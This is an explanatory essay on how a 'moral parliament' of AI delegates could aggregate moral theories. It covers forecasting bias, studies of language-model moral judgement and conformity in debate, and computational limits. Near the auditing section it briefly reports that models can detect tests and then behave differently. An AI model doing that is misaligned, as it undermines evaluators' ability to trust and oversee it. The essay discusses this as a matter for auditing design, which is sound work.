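For example, suppose a project has a scale of 100, with 90% of its benefits going to people and 10% to birds and mammals. It scores 90 under a worldview that counts only people, and 95 under one that also counts birds and mammals with an importance of 0.5. The tool also accounts for when the beneficiaries live, whether the project creates good things or prevents bad ones, what kind of value it produces and how risky it is.

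A later version of the tool compares ways of helping farmed animals. Its table multiplies estimates of how many animals $1 million would help by two sets of moral weights, one from Rethink Priorities' own research and one based on features of the nervous system such as the number of neurons.

| Animal | Number helped | Weighted total, first set | Weighted total, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 23 million | 1.9 million |
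| Fish | 5 million | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1.3 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 200 million | 570,000 |

The forecast is the same in both cases, but the first set of weights favours shrimp and the second favours chickens. Under the second set, chickens lead by a wide margin after the tool adjusts for the chance that a project fails or that the animals aren't sentient.

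Delegates can share a forecast only if it records everything that any of them cares about. A delegate whose theory is about promises, for example, can't use a forecast that counts deaths but not broken promises. The forecast must also show the whole range of outcomes, not just an average, because some of the tool's worldviews are more averse to risk than others. Delegates might also disagree about the facts. The tool avoids this by treating factual beliefs as part of the project, but defenders of different moral theories may well disagree about whether insects are sentient.

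A shared forecast does not determine which voting or bargaining rule a moral parliament should use. Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, as a parliament. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates considered nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

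| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the most credible worldview | Mostly projects against global catastrophes |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting, Nash bargaining or separate budgets | Divided among many projects |

These results show how the rules work, but they are weak evidence about which projects are best. Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in a plausible order, so using the tool to check those rankings would be largely circular. Rethink Priorities also warns that a single score may misrepresent deontologists, who might care more about whether a project is permissible than about how much value it produces.

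### Language models as delegates

Other designers have tried to get delegates' judgements from language models, without writing a formula for each theory. In a proposal for automated parliaments, each delegate consists of three models. A generator answers a moral question from the point of view of the delegate's theory. A modifier revises the others' answers to bring them closer to its theory while keeping them acceptable to the other delegates. Finally, evaluators for all the theories score each revised answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

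This takes little computation. Three delegates need 18 calls to a language model, for three answers, six revisions and nine scores, and twenty delegates need 800. But the last step only maximises expected choiceworthiness, on a common scale that the designers have stipulated, so any compromise has to come from the revisions. To encourage compromise, the designers would train modifiers to write answers that score well with every evaluator, but reward a winning answer only if it also scored well by the modifier's own theory.

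The designers have tested only the evaluators. They showed early versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, along with the scores people had chosen for them under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers under each theory. The models' total squared errors were 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, on average 57% lower than when the same models gave each answer a single score for all three theories.

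The comparison favored the parliament, because a single number can't match three different scores and the models that gave single numbers hadn't seen the 40 examples. A better baseline would ignore the new questions and always give each theory's average score from the examples. On the designers' published data, that would produce a total squared error of about 3.9, barely worse than ChatGPT's. The evaluators were typically off by between a fifth and a quarter of the scale. Running more simulations would not correct an error in how a delegate applies its theory. Current models would probably do much better, but showing this would require harder questions and a proper baseline.

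### How well AI forecasts and judges plans now

AI systems can now forecast many real events about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

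In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes much of the progress to speed, since a language model can do a week of the article writer's research in half an hour. At half an hour per plan, one copy of a model would need 57 years to research a million plans, but a thousand copies would need only three weeks. The same article notes that the systems are sometimes overconfident and still make mistakes with probabilities.

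Judging a plan is harder than answering most tournament questions. Those questions are usually about the next few months, while a delegate has to predict what would happen under each of many plans, sometimes over centuries. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one system how likely a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections was to succeed by 2040. Nobody will be able to check the answer for years, and nobody could ever have checked it if the project had never started.

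Developers can improve a forecaster by giving it only the information available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. But a delegate also has to judge plans that people rejected, and it can't learn from their results because there is no record of what would have happened.

Some tests therefore use expert opinion in place of results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed clear preferences. In August, the best model agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

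With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's score is not clearly better than guessing, even though AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. A delegate built on such models might accurately predict whether a laboratory will open on time but be unable to tell which of two research programmes deserves the laboratory.

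## Whether approximation errors favour some moral theories

A parliament that relies on imperfect forecasts will sometimes choose the wrong plan. If the mistakes affect every theory about equally, the parliament's decisions get worse but the theories keep their shares of influence. Theories that are affected more than others lose influence that their credence entitles them to, even when the machine counts every vote correctly. A designer could tilt the parliament this way unintentionally by picking a forecasting method that works better for utilitarianism than for Kantianism.

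### One theory with noisy scores

In a hypothetical example, not taken from published work, theories A and B have equal credence and the parliament has 1,000 plans to choose from. Each theory's true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independent of the other's. The machine computes A's scores exactly, but its estimate of each B score contains a random error, also with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It picks the plan with the highest total.

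The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's total is about 3.24 times the standard deviation of all the totals. A theory's expected gain is

3.24 × (covariance of its true scores with the totals) / (standard deviation of the totals),

where the covariance measures how closely the two move together. Without errors, the totals have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and each theory's covariance with them is 1. Each theory therefore gains 3.24/√2 = 2.29. With errors in B's scores, the variance rises to 3 and both covariances stay at 1, so each theory gains 3.24/√3 = 1.87.

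The errors hurt A exactly as much as B, because a plan can win through a lucky error rather than because it is good under either theory. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, each theory would gain only 0.98. This is a good reason to correct B's readings before adding them, and the choice of correction determines which theory bears the loss.

The machine could rescale the readings so that both theories' readings have the same variance. B's readings have a variance of 2, so it would divide them by √2. The totals would then have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1/√2 with B's true scores. Alternatively, the machine could replace each reading with the best estimate of the true score. Half the variance in B's readings comes from error, so the best estimate is half the reading. The totals would then have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5 with B's true scores.

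| How the machine treats B's scores | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.29 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| Raw readings | 1.87 | 1.87 | 3.74 | 3.50 |
| Readings with equal variance | 2.29 | 1.62 | 3.91 | 3.71 |
| Best estimates | 2.65 | 1.32 | 3.97 | 3.50 |

Of the three ways to handle the errors, using best estimates gives the highest sum. It also shifts the most influence to A, the theory that is easier to evaluate. A then does better than it would if the machine could read both theories' scores without error.

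The last column shows what the delegates would agree to if they bargained before seeing any readings. Suppose the disagreement point is a plan picked at random, which scores 0 on average by both theories. The Nash bargaining solution is then equal variance, since no other weight on B's readings gives a higher product of the two theories' average scores. Under that bargain, the errors in B's scores make B worse off and do not benefit A.

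### Short horizons and missing information

Random errors are the mildest case because they do not push B's scores in any particular direction, whereas cutting a forecast short does. Suppose the machine's forecast covers only 50 years. Plan X produces 10 points a year for 50 years and then nothing. Plan Y produces nothing for 50 years and then 1 point a year for 10,000 years. A theory that discounts the future by 5% a year scores X at about 185 and Y at about 1.5, so the cut-off hardly affects it. Total utilitarianism scores X at 500 and Y at 10,000, but because of the cut-off its delegate sees a score of zero for Y and supports X.

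The short horizon favours theories that give most weight to the near future. It also hides the delegates' disagreement. Both appear to want X, so they have no reason to bargain, and nobody who saw the unanimous vote would suspect a problem.

The bias can reverse if the machine extrapolates trends instead of stopping. An error of 0.1 percentage points in an annual growth rate changes the result by about 5% after 50 years, but by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 years. If the machine adds raw scores, such an error could make total utilitarianism determine every decision. Giving the theories' scores equal variance prevents this. But if the machine also uses a short horizon, the utilitarian delegate will use its full influence on effects over the next 50 years, which may be a tiny part of what matters under its theory.

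Forecasts can also leave out effects that matter only under some theories. Suppose that half the variance in B's true scores comes from effects the machine records, such as deaths, and half from effects it doesn't, such as broken promises. If the machine adds A's scores to the recorded part of B's, A gains 2.65 and B gains 1.32. These are the same gains as with best estimates, but here the machine has reduced B's influence without anyone deciding to.

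B does even worse if the plans that look best under A tend to involve breaking promises. With a correlation of −0.5 between A's scores and the unrecorded part of B's, A still gains 2.65 but B gains only 0.39. With a complete forecast, each theory would gain 1.84. If the forecast omits everything that matters under a theory, all plans look equally good under that theory, so a program using the Nash formula would have to exclude the theory.

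Omissions usually favour theories about effects that people already measure, such as deaths and income, over theories about consent, intentions or promises. Different data can reverse this. For example, a machine that checks plans against a database of contracts would reliably detect broken agreements but might miss a small loss of wellbeing spread across millions of people.

### Sampled plans and stored rules

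A machine that can't examine every plan might generate 1,000 at random and let the delegates choose among them. This favours moral theories under which more plans are acceptable. If one plan in ten is acceptable under a theory, the chance that the sample contains no acceptable plan is less than one in 10^45. If only one plan in a million is acceptable, the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 0.1%, and the machine would need about three million samples to raise that to 95%.

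A theory can be this hard to satisfy without being extreme. If it contains 20 prohibitions, and a random plan has an independent 50% chance of breaking each one, about one plan in a million breaks none. The designer could reverse the bias by having the machine generate only plans that break no prohibitions. All 1,000 plans would then satisfy the theory, but the other delegates would never see a plan that broke even one, so the theory would have a veto over the agenda, however low its credence.

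It would be fairer to let each delegate search for plans and add some to the list. Suppose the delegate of the demanding theory adds 50 plans that satisfy it, and each has an independent 10% chance of also satisfying the less demanding theory. There is then a 99.5% chance that at least one plan satisfies both. The planner in the Frank-Wolfe method also searches on behalf of all the theories, so it avoids much of this problem if it searches equally well for each.

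Stored rules favour theories whose verdicts fit the form of the rule. A rule against breaking promises is always right under a theory based on promises. Under utilitarianism, however, keeping a promise might be 1 point better than breaking it in 99 cases out of 100, and 200 points worse in the remaining case. Always keeping promises would then gain 99 points and lose 200 over those 100 cases. But a rule that approves any project whose measured benefits exceed its costs would suit utilitarianism but not the theory based on promises.

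Reopening the bargain when the stakes are unusual limits the damage only if the machine monitors the stakes under every theory. If it reopened the bargain only when lives were at risk, it would protect utilitarianism from a bad rule about promises, but not a theory about promises from a bad rule about costs. Old rules also preserve the credences held when the delegates agreed to them, which hurts any theory that has since become more plausible.

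### Overestimated gains

Searching through many plans tends to turn up ones the machine has overrated. In the example with 1,000 plans and raw readings, B's reading for the winning plan averages 3.74, twice its true score of 1.87. Doubling all of B's scores would not affect a Nash bargain, but other kinds of overestimate would, because a theory's weight in the bargain is its credence divided by its gain. If the machine exaggerates a theory's gain, it will give that theory too little weight.

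Suppose the delegates of two equally credible theories, A and B, divide $100 million. Each theory gains 1 point for every million that goes to its own projects and gets nothing if the delegates fail to agree. The Nash solution is an equal split. Now suppose the machine wrongly predicts that any agreement would bring B another 20 points, perhaps through some technology that never arrives. If B's share is y million, the machine maximises (100 − y)(y + 20), which gives B $40 million and therefore 40 points instead of 50.

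If the machine simply added the scores, the imaginary 20 points would have no effect, because they raise the total for every division equally. The bias reverses if the machine instead overestimates B's disagreement point (what B would get without a deal) by 20 points. It then maximises (100 − y)(y − 20) and gives B $60 million. A delegate who could influence the forecasts would therefore want to understate what its theory gains from agreement and overstate what it would get without one.

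### What tests of language models have found

Language models may add biases of their own, because they have learned some moral theories better than others and because they influence one another when they talk. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a benchmark for moral reasoning that includes 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists of what good reasoning under the assigned theory should contain, and a language model used them to grade the reasoning of 14 models.

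| Theory | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9% | – |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 64.8% | – |
| Aristotle's virtue ethics | 58.0% | 27.9%, 74.7% |
| Gauthier's contractarianism (morality as a deal for mutual advantage) | 56.7% | 27.3%, 72.2% |
| Scanlon's contractualism (principles nobody could reasonably reject) | – | 41.3%, 72% |

The models did significantly better on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning than on virtue ethics and contractarianism. A parliament with these models as delegates would probably make more mistakes when representing virtue ethics than when representing Kantian ethics. But each theory had its own dilemmas and checklists, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. Scores also varied much more between models than between theories. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored between 72% and 75% on each of the three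 theories for which a range was reported, so choosing a good model might remove much of the imbalance.

Delegates also need to give the same answer when the same plan is described differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote the dilemmas without changing the conflict and asked four models who was at fault. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as asking a model the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

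Changing the instructions could have an even larger effect. About 23% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves first, and 55% changed when they gave free-form advice instead of choosing a label. Among the changes that reversed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,715 cleared the narrator and 395 blamed the narrator. Averaging many answers to the same prompt would not remove this kind of error, because the error pushes most of the answers in the same direction.

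When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the content of the dilemmas, about half the verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped, compared with 9% of those that blamed the other party. Theories that often blame both sides might therefore have noisier scores than theories that usually blame one.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions within a single theory. They gave three small models four dilemmas and asked about each in three ways per theory, using language that suggested the theory without naming it. They then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Of the 36 pairs for each theory, 9 were contradictory for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics.

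The evidence that models apply deontology less consistently than other theories is weak. Seven of deontology's nine contradictions came from one dilemma, about lying to a dying mother with dementia. The wording of the questions also favoured different answers. One described the lie as a violation of a universal duty, while another described telling the truth as rigid rule-following that harms a vulnerable person. A model that partly agreed with both would look inconsistent, though a deontologist might also feel torn between the two duties. The ranking is also roughly the opposite of the one in *MOREBENCH*, where the models did best on Kantian reasoning.

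### When models deliberate together

Delegates can change one another's verdicts, and how they do so depends on the rules of the discussion. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 dilemmas from the same forum for up to four rounds. The models either answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, or took turns, so that later speakers had seen the earlier verdicts.

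When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its initial verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to conform. Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement in the first round if Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. With all three models taking turns, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the narrator when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

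If GPT-4.1 represented utilitarianism and Claude represented Kantianism, utilitarianism would do well in simultaneous debates and badly in debates that Claude opened. Neither result would depend on the credence in the theories. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that instructions to value consensus made all the models revise their verdicts more often, but GPT-4.1 still revised its verdicts least often.

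Using copies of one model for every delegate would remove differences in temperament, but it may not remove the bias. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model rated the dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed them for six rounds. The groups were more accepting in dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, with about 1.8 times the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

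All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. The cause is unclear. In five of the six models, groups were more willing to endorse harming some people to help others. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their estimates for the individual models mostly show the opposite.

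Unlike this experiment, a moral parliament would assign a theory to each delegate. A Kantian delegate with firm instructions might not shift at all. If it did, utilitarianism would gain influence both through its own delegates and through Kantian delegates who had become more willing to accept direct harm. The designers could detect this by asking each delegate to score the plans before and after the discussion.

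### More capable delegates

More capable models seem to resist social pressure better. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had each model discuss moral dilemmas with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. When two copies disagreed with the model, the five more capable models still became more confident in their original answers, while the two less capable models became less confident. When all three disagreed, the more capable models gave up their answers in 41.5% of trials and the less capable ones in 91.5%.

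With weaker models, then, a delegate for a minority theory might give way because it was outnumbered, and its theory would lose influence before the vote. More capable models would protect minority theories better. But firmness also has a drawback, because the models discounted arguments for views far from their own. They moved 30% to 50% of the way towards positions up to two points from their own on a seven-point scale, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards positions at least four points away. A delegate for an unusual theory might therefore persuade few others, however good its argument.

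Reasoning for longer does not guarantee stable verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Changes in the instructions still flipped 19.4% of the models' verdicts. QwQ-32B often reconsidered its answers but was the least stable of the four.

Today's best models are far more capable than most of the models in these experiments, and a superintelligence would be more capable still, so the percentages are a poor guide to how its delegates would behave. The biases that come from short horizons, missing information and limited sampling are likely to last longer, because they affect any machine that cannot compute everything, even one that applies each theory perfectly to the information it has.

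### Equal accuracy and equal budgets

One remedy is to make the machine equally accurate for every theory, which it could do by adding errors to A's scores until they are as unreliable as B's. In the example with 1,000 plans, each theory would then gain 1.62 points. Compared with equal variance, this would reduce A's gain by 0.67 points without increasing B's.

Improving B's scores works much better. If the machine averages ten independent readings of each of B's scores and then gives both theories equal variance, B's gain rises from 1.62 to 2.19, close to the 2.29 it would get without errors. But the readings have to be independent. If all ten forecasts leave out broken promises, their average will too, and ten copies of a model that tends to find the narrator blameless will mostly make the same mistake.

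Giving each theory the same computing time is easier to enforce than equal accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. If theory B's scores vary ten times as much as theory A's from one simulated future to the next, the machine needs 100 times as many simulations to estimate them with the same error. With the same number of simulations for each theory, the error in B's scores would be ten times as large. Equal computing time also rewards splitting a theory into variants. If utilitarianism is split into ten versions and each gets as much time as the original theory did, utilitarians get ten times as much computing time as before.

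Allocating computing time in proportion to credence would prevent this, but a theory with 1% credence would then have poor forecasts as well as a small vote. A better rule might set a minimum accuracy for every broad family of theories and divide the remaining computing time by credence.

The same reasoning setting can mean very different amounts of computation in different models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 dilemmas to five models, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once on a light setting. On the light setting, average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Turning reasoning up changed 1% to 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The moral framework that the models said they were using changed more often, in 9% to 19% of dilemmas. The dilemmas had no answer key, so we can't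 tell from this experiment whether the additional reasoning made the verdicts more accurate.

### Audits with known answers

Researchers could also find out whether an approximate method's errors favour some theories by testing it on decisions small enough to solve exactly and averaging each theory's loss over many of them. If a theory's loss had a standard deviation of 1 point across decisions, 400 decisions would be enough to estimate its average loss to within about 0.1 points. The test decisions should include effects that matter to only one theory, such as a broken promise that harms nobody, to reveal what the forecasts omit.

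Auditors could repeat a debate with the delegates speaking in every possible order and check whether the result changes. They could also collect each delegate's scores privately before the discussion. The parliament could then use those scores in the Nash formula and use the discussion only to propose new plans, which the delegates would also have to score privately. This would limit both conformity and any drift towards one theory.

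Checking only whether delegates are consistent would not be enough, because training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory, judged its own arguments in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it preferred. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed when the options appeared in reverse order fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with the narrator about as often as before.

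Auditors also can't rely on a delegate's own account of which theory it is applying, since Madur found that this account often changes while the verdict stays the same. Models can often detect tests, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen note, and may then behave differently, so auditors would do better to mix test decisions in with real ones. But small decisions with known answers can't test forecasts that reach centuries ahead, where errors may be largest and most uneven.

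### Whether discounting uncertain scores is a bias

Someone could object that no remedy is needed. If half the variance in a set of readings comes from error, a reading of 2 is evidence for a true score of about 1, and a rational decision-maker should use 1. If B were the only theory, its delegate would have no complaint, since halving all of B's scores leaves their order unchanged. Using the full readings would give moral weight to lucky errors.

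This is right if the theories' true scores share a common scale. Using best estimates instead of raw readings then raises A's gain by 0.78 and lowers B's by 0.55, a net improvement. Anyone who maximises expected choiceworthiness should accept the result, even if the same theory loses in every decision.

Without a common scale, the sum of the gains has no meaning, and the argument shows only that B's scores are uncertain, not that A should benefit from the uncertainty. With best estimates, A gains 2.65, more than the 2.29 it would get if the machine knew every score. With equal variance, A gains 2.29 whether or not B's scores contain errors. Equal variance therefore fits the aim of a moral parliament better, since a theory's influence is supposed to depend on how plausible it is, not on how easy it is to evaluate.

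Discounting is also correct only if the machine estimates its own uncertainty well. Suppose it overestimates the standard deviation of the errors in B's scores as 2 when the real figure is 1. It will divide B's readings by five instead of by two, and A will gain 3.12 while B gains 0.62. Similarly, the machine is right to use a 50-year horizon if it cannot tell whether a plan's later effects will be good or bad, because its best estimate of them is then zero. But if it stopped at 50 years to save computing time, it may be ignoring effects it could have predicted.

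Discounting also gives some delegates a reason to oppose spending on better forecasts. If the machine uses best estimates, removing the errors from B's scores would raise B's gain from 1.32 to 2.29 but lower A's from 2.65 to 2.29, so A's delegate would vote against the research even if it were free. If the machine used equal variance instead, A would lose nothing. A parliament that uses best estimates should therefore settle its forecasting budget before the delegates know whose scores are least reliable.

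## What greater computing power would change

Many of the errors that favour one theory over another come from cutting a calculation short, so a faster machine should make fewer of them. How much it gains depends on its method. The table shows roughly how many yes-or-no choices a machine could handle in 10^30 steps, and how many it could handle with a trillion times as much computing power.

| Steps needed for n choices | Choices with 10^30 steps | Choices with a trillion times as many |
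|---|---|---|
| 2^n (checking every plan) | 100 | 140 |
| 2^√n | 9,900 | 19,500 |
| n³ | 10 billion | 100 trillion |

A computer a trillion times faster could check every plan for only about 40 more yes-or-no choices, because a trillion is about 2^40. Even the 10^120 or so operations that the universe can support would be enough to check every plan for only 398 choices. A quantum computer could search 2^n plans in roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so it could handle about twice as many choices as an ordinary computer in the same number of steps. At 10^30 steps per second, a quantum search of the plans for 300 choices would still take 45 million years.

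A better method can therefore matter far more than a faster machine. The middle row shows subexponential growth, which is eventually slower than 2^n, or even 1.01^n, but faster than any fixed power of n. Until recently, most computer scientists believed that no subexponential method existed for 3-SAT, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved this belief, called the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's method counts exactly how many assignments satisfy the conditions, using subexponential time and polynomial memory.

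Counting is useful for forecasts as well as searches. If a formula of this kind describes which results of 300 coin tosses lead to a disaster, the probability of the disaster is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^300. But experts disagree about the practical value of the discovery. Ryan Williams of MIT, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, calls it a theoretical result that could lead to much more efficient computing in many settings. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that no version of it will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

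### Solvers that usually work

Those solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and keeps guessing until it reaches a contradiction. It then finds the combination of guesses responsible and adds a condition that rules it out, which can eliminate an enormous number of assignments at once. The technique still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it routinely handles industrial problems with millions of variables.

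Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a similar success with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places and is NP-hard. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best. In May 2004, they proved that his route was the shortest, after using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor.

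A parliament could use both parts of this work in the Frank-Wolfe method. If a solver returns a good plan and a proof that no plan has a weighted gain more than 2% above the current mixture's, the mixture's Nash product is within 2% of the ideal. The machine can then stop, even if it hasn't found the best plan.

The Swedish researchers had an exact table of distances, while a parliament has to rely on forecasts. If a forecast of a plan's effects could be wrong by 10%, proving that the plan is within 0.01% of the best according to the forecasts would be a poor use of computing time. Some problems are also designed to be hard to solve. For example, a rival could use cryptographic codes to hide its intentions from a machine used to predict its response.

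People and institutions already act without solving such problems exactly. Legislatures pass budgets with thousands of interacting items without first computing the best one, which shows that an agent can act sensibly without finding the ideal plan. This is weaker evidence that practical methods come close to the ideal bargain, since nobody knows how far a typical budget is from the one a moral parliament would choose.

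### More options and longer consequences

A more capable system would also identify options that a weaker one would miss. If it had a trillion times as much computing power but identified 50 more yes-or-no choices, it would be further from checking every plan than the weaker one. It would also have more possible interactions between choices to consider. There are about 45,000 pairs among 300 choices and about 450 million among 30,000, and the choices in any pair might interact, as when building a dam would flood a laboratory.

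Longer forecasts raise the same difficulty. In the earlier epidemic example, each extra week multiplies the number of possible series of test reports by ten. With a trillion times more computing power, a machine that examines every series could plan only 12 weeks further ahead. Better data can also have a limited effect. If a small error in a forecast doubles every month, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by about ten months.

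But a superintelligence doesn't have to consider every option it can see. It could give its parliament the same list of options a human committee would draw up, with better forecasts for each. Its approximation error might still be larger than the committee's, because the ideal procedure would choose from a far longer list. So decisions can improve even as the approximation error grows.

A longer list of plans can still lower one theory's score, even if the machine computes the bargain perfectly. Suppose two equally credible theories have disagreement scores of zero. Each has a favourite plan that scores 100 by its own standards and 0 by the other's, and a compromise scores 75 by both. The compromise is the Nash solution because the product of its scores, 5,625, is the highest. A more capable machine then discovers a plan that scores 100 by the first theory and 70 by the second. Its product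 is 7,000, so it becomes the new Nash solution, and the second theory's score falls from 75 to 70. If the second theory's delegate foresaw this, it would vote against searching for new plans.

### What an answer to P versus NP would mean

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether P equals NP. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, but these do not settle the question. VP ≠ VNP is about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently using only arithmetic. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are shortcuts for computing large determinants, but Anthropic's paper proves that no series of additions and multiplications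 can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps.

After these and other results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, as reported in Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP, but repeats in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) his prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

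Fortnow's main reason in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) is that a proof must rule out every fast algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody understands. A reader replied that Turing's short proof about programs that never stop also rules out infinitely many algorithms. Another reader answered that Turing's result is easier because it holds however long the algorithms run. Fortnow's prediction should be treated with caution, because he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs for him within five years and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

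The table shows what each answer would mean for a parliament. The middle column applies only if a proof of P = NP comes with a method fast enough to use.

| Problem | If P = NP | If P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best single plan, when each plan is quick to score | Fast | No fast method always works |
| Find an equilibrium of the delegates' negotiation from a table of scores | Fast | Still unknown |
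| Find a winning strategy in a long game against a rival | Possibly still hard | No fast method always works |
| Predict whether any given program will ever stop | Impossible | Impossible |

A usable method would also solve voting problems that involve one search inside another, because the machine could build the method for the inner search into the outer problem. But P could equal NP even if every method were too slow to use. If the best method took n^100 steps for n choices, 300 choices would need about 10^248 steps, far more than checking all 2 × 10^90 plans would take.

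A proof that P ≠ NP would change less, since most experts already assume it. Fortnow points out that solvers and neural networks can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. He thinks AI already provides most of the benefits of P = NP, and he struggles to name a practical problem, apart from breaking codes, that still needs it. He may be too optimistic about moral decisions, because a parliament that overlooks a much better compromise may have no sign that it exists, whereas the Swedish researchers could measure how much a better route might save. A proof either way would still leave open which credences or disagreement point the machine should use.

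### How long agreement takes

Some limits apply even to agents with unlimited computing power. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studied how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they agree. In the paper's model, there are N agents and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a quantity between 0 and 1 that all the agents try to estimate. Each agent has its own prior (the probabilities it starts with) and private information about the true state.

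The agents take turns announcing messages, such as their current estimates. After each message, the others discard any state in which the sender would have announced something different. Once the information that remains is compatible with a single shared prior, they adopt that prior and continue until their estimates are close. The goal is for every two agents to be within ε of each other on every task, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that, up to a constant factor, the agents need at most

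MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term covers the search for a shared prior, and the second covers the discussion after they find one. Suppose that 20 agents want to agree on one quantity that depends on 300 yes-or-no facts. There are 2^300 states, so the first term alone is about 8 × 10^92.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound: in some cases, the agents must exchange at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 20 agents, one task and an ε of 0.1, this is only about 1,300 bits. If each of 2^300 plans were a separate task, it would be about 3 × 10^93 bits. Faster thinking doesn't reduce the communication required, because an agent can't deduce a private fact that nobody has revealed. The lower bound doesn't contain D, so a better protocol might avoid the enormous first term. When the agents have limited computing power and their messages are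 noisy, the running time of Nayebi's protocol grows exponentially with the numbers of states, tasks and agents.

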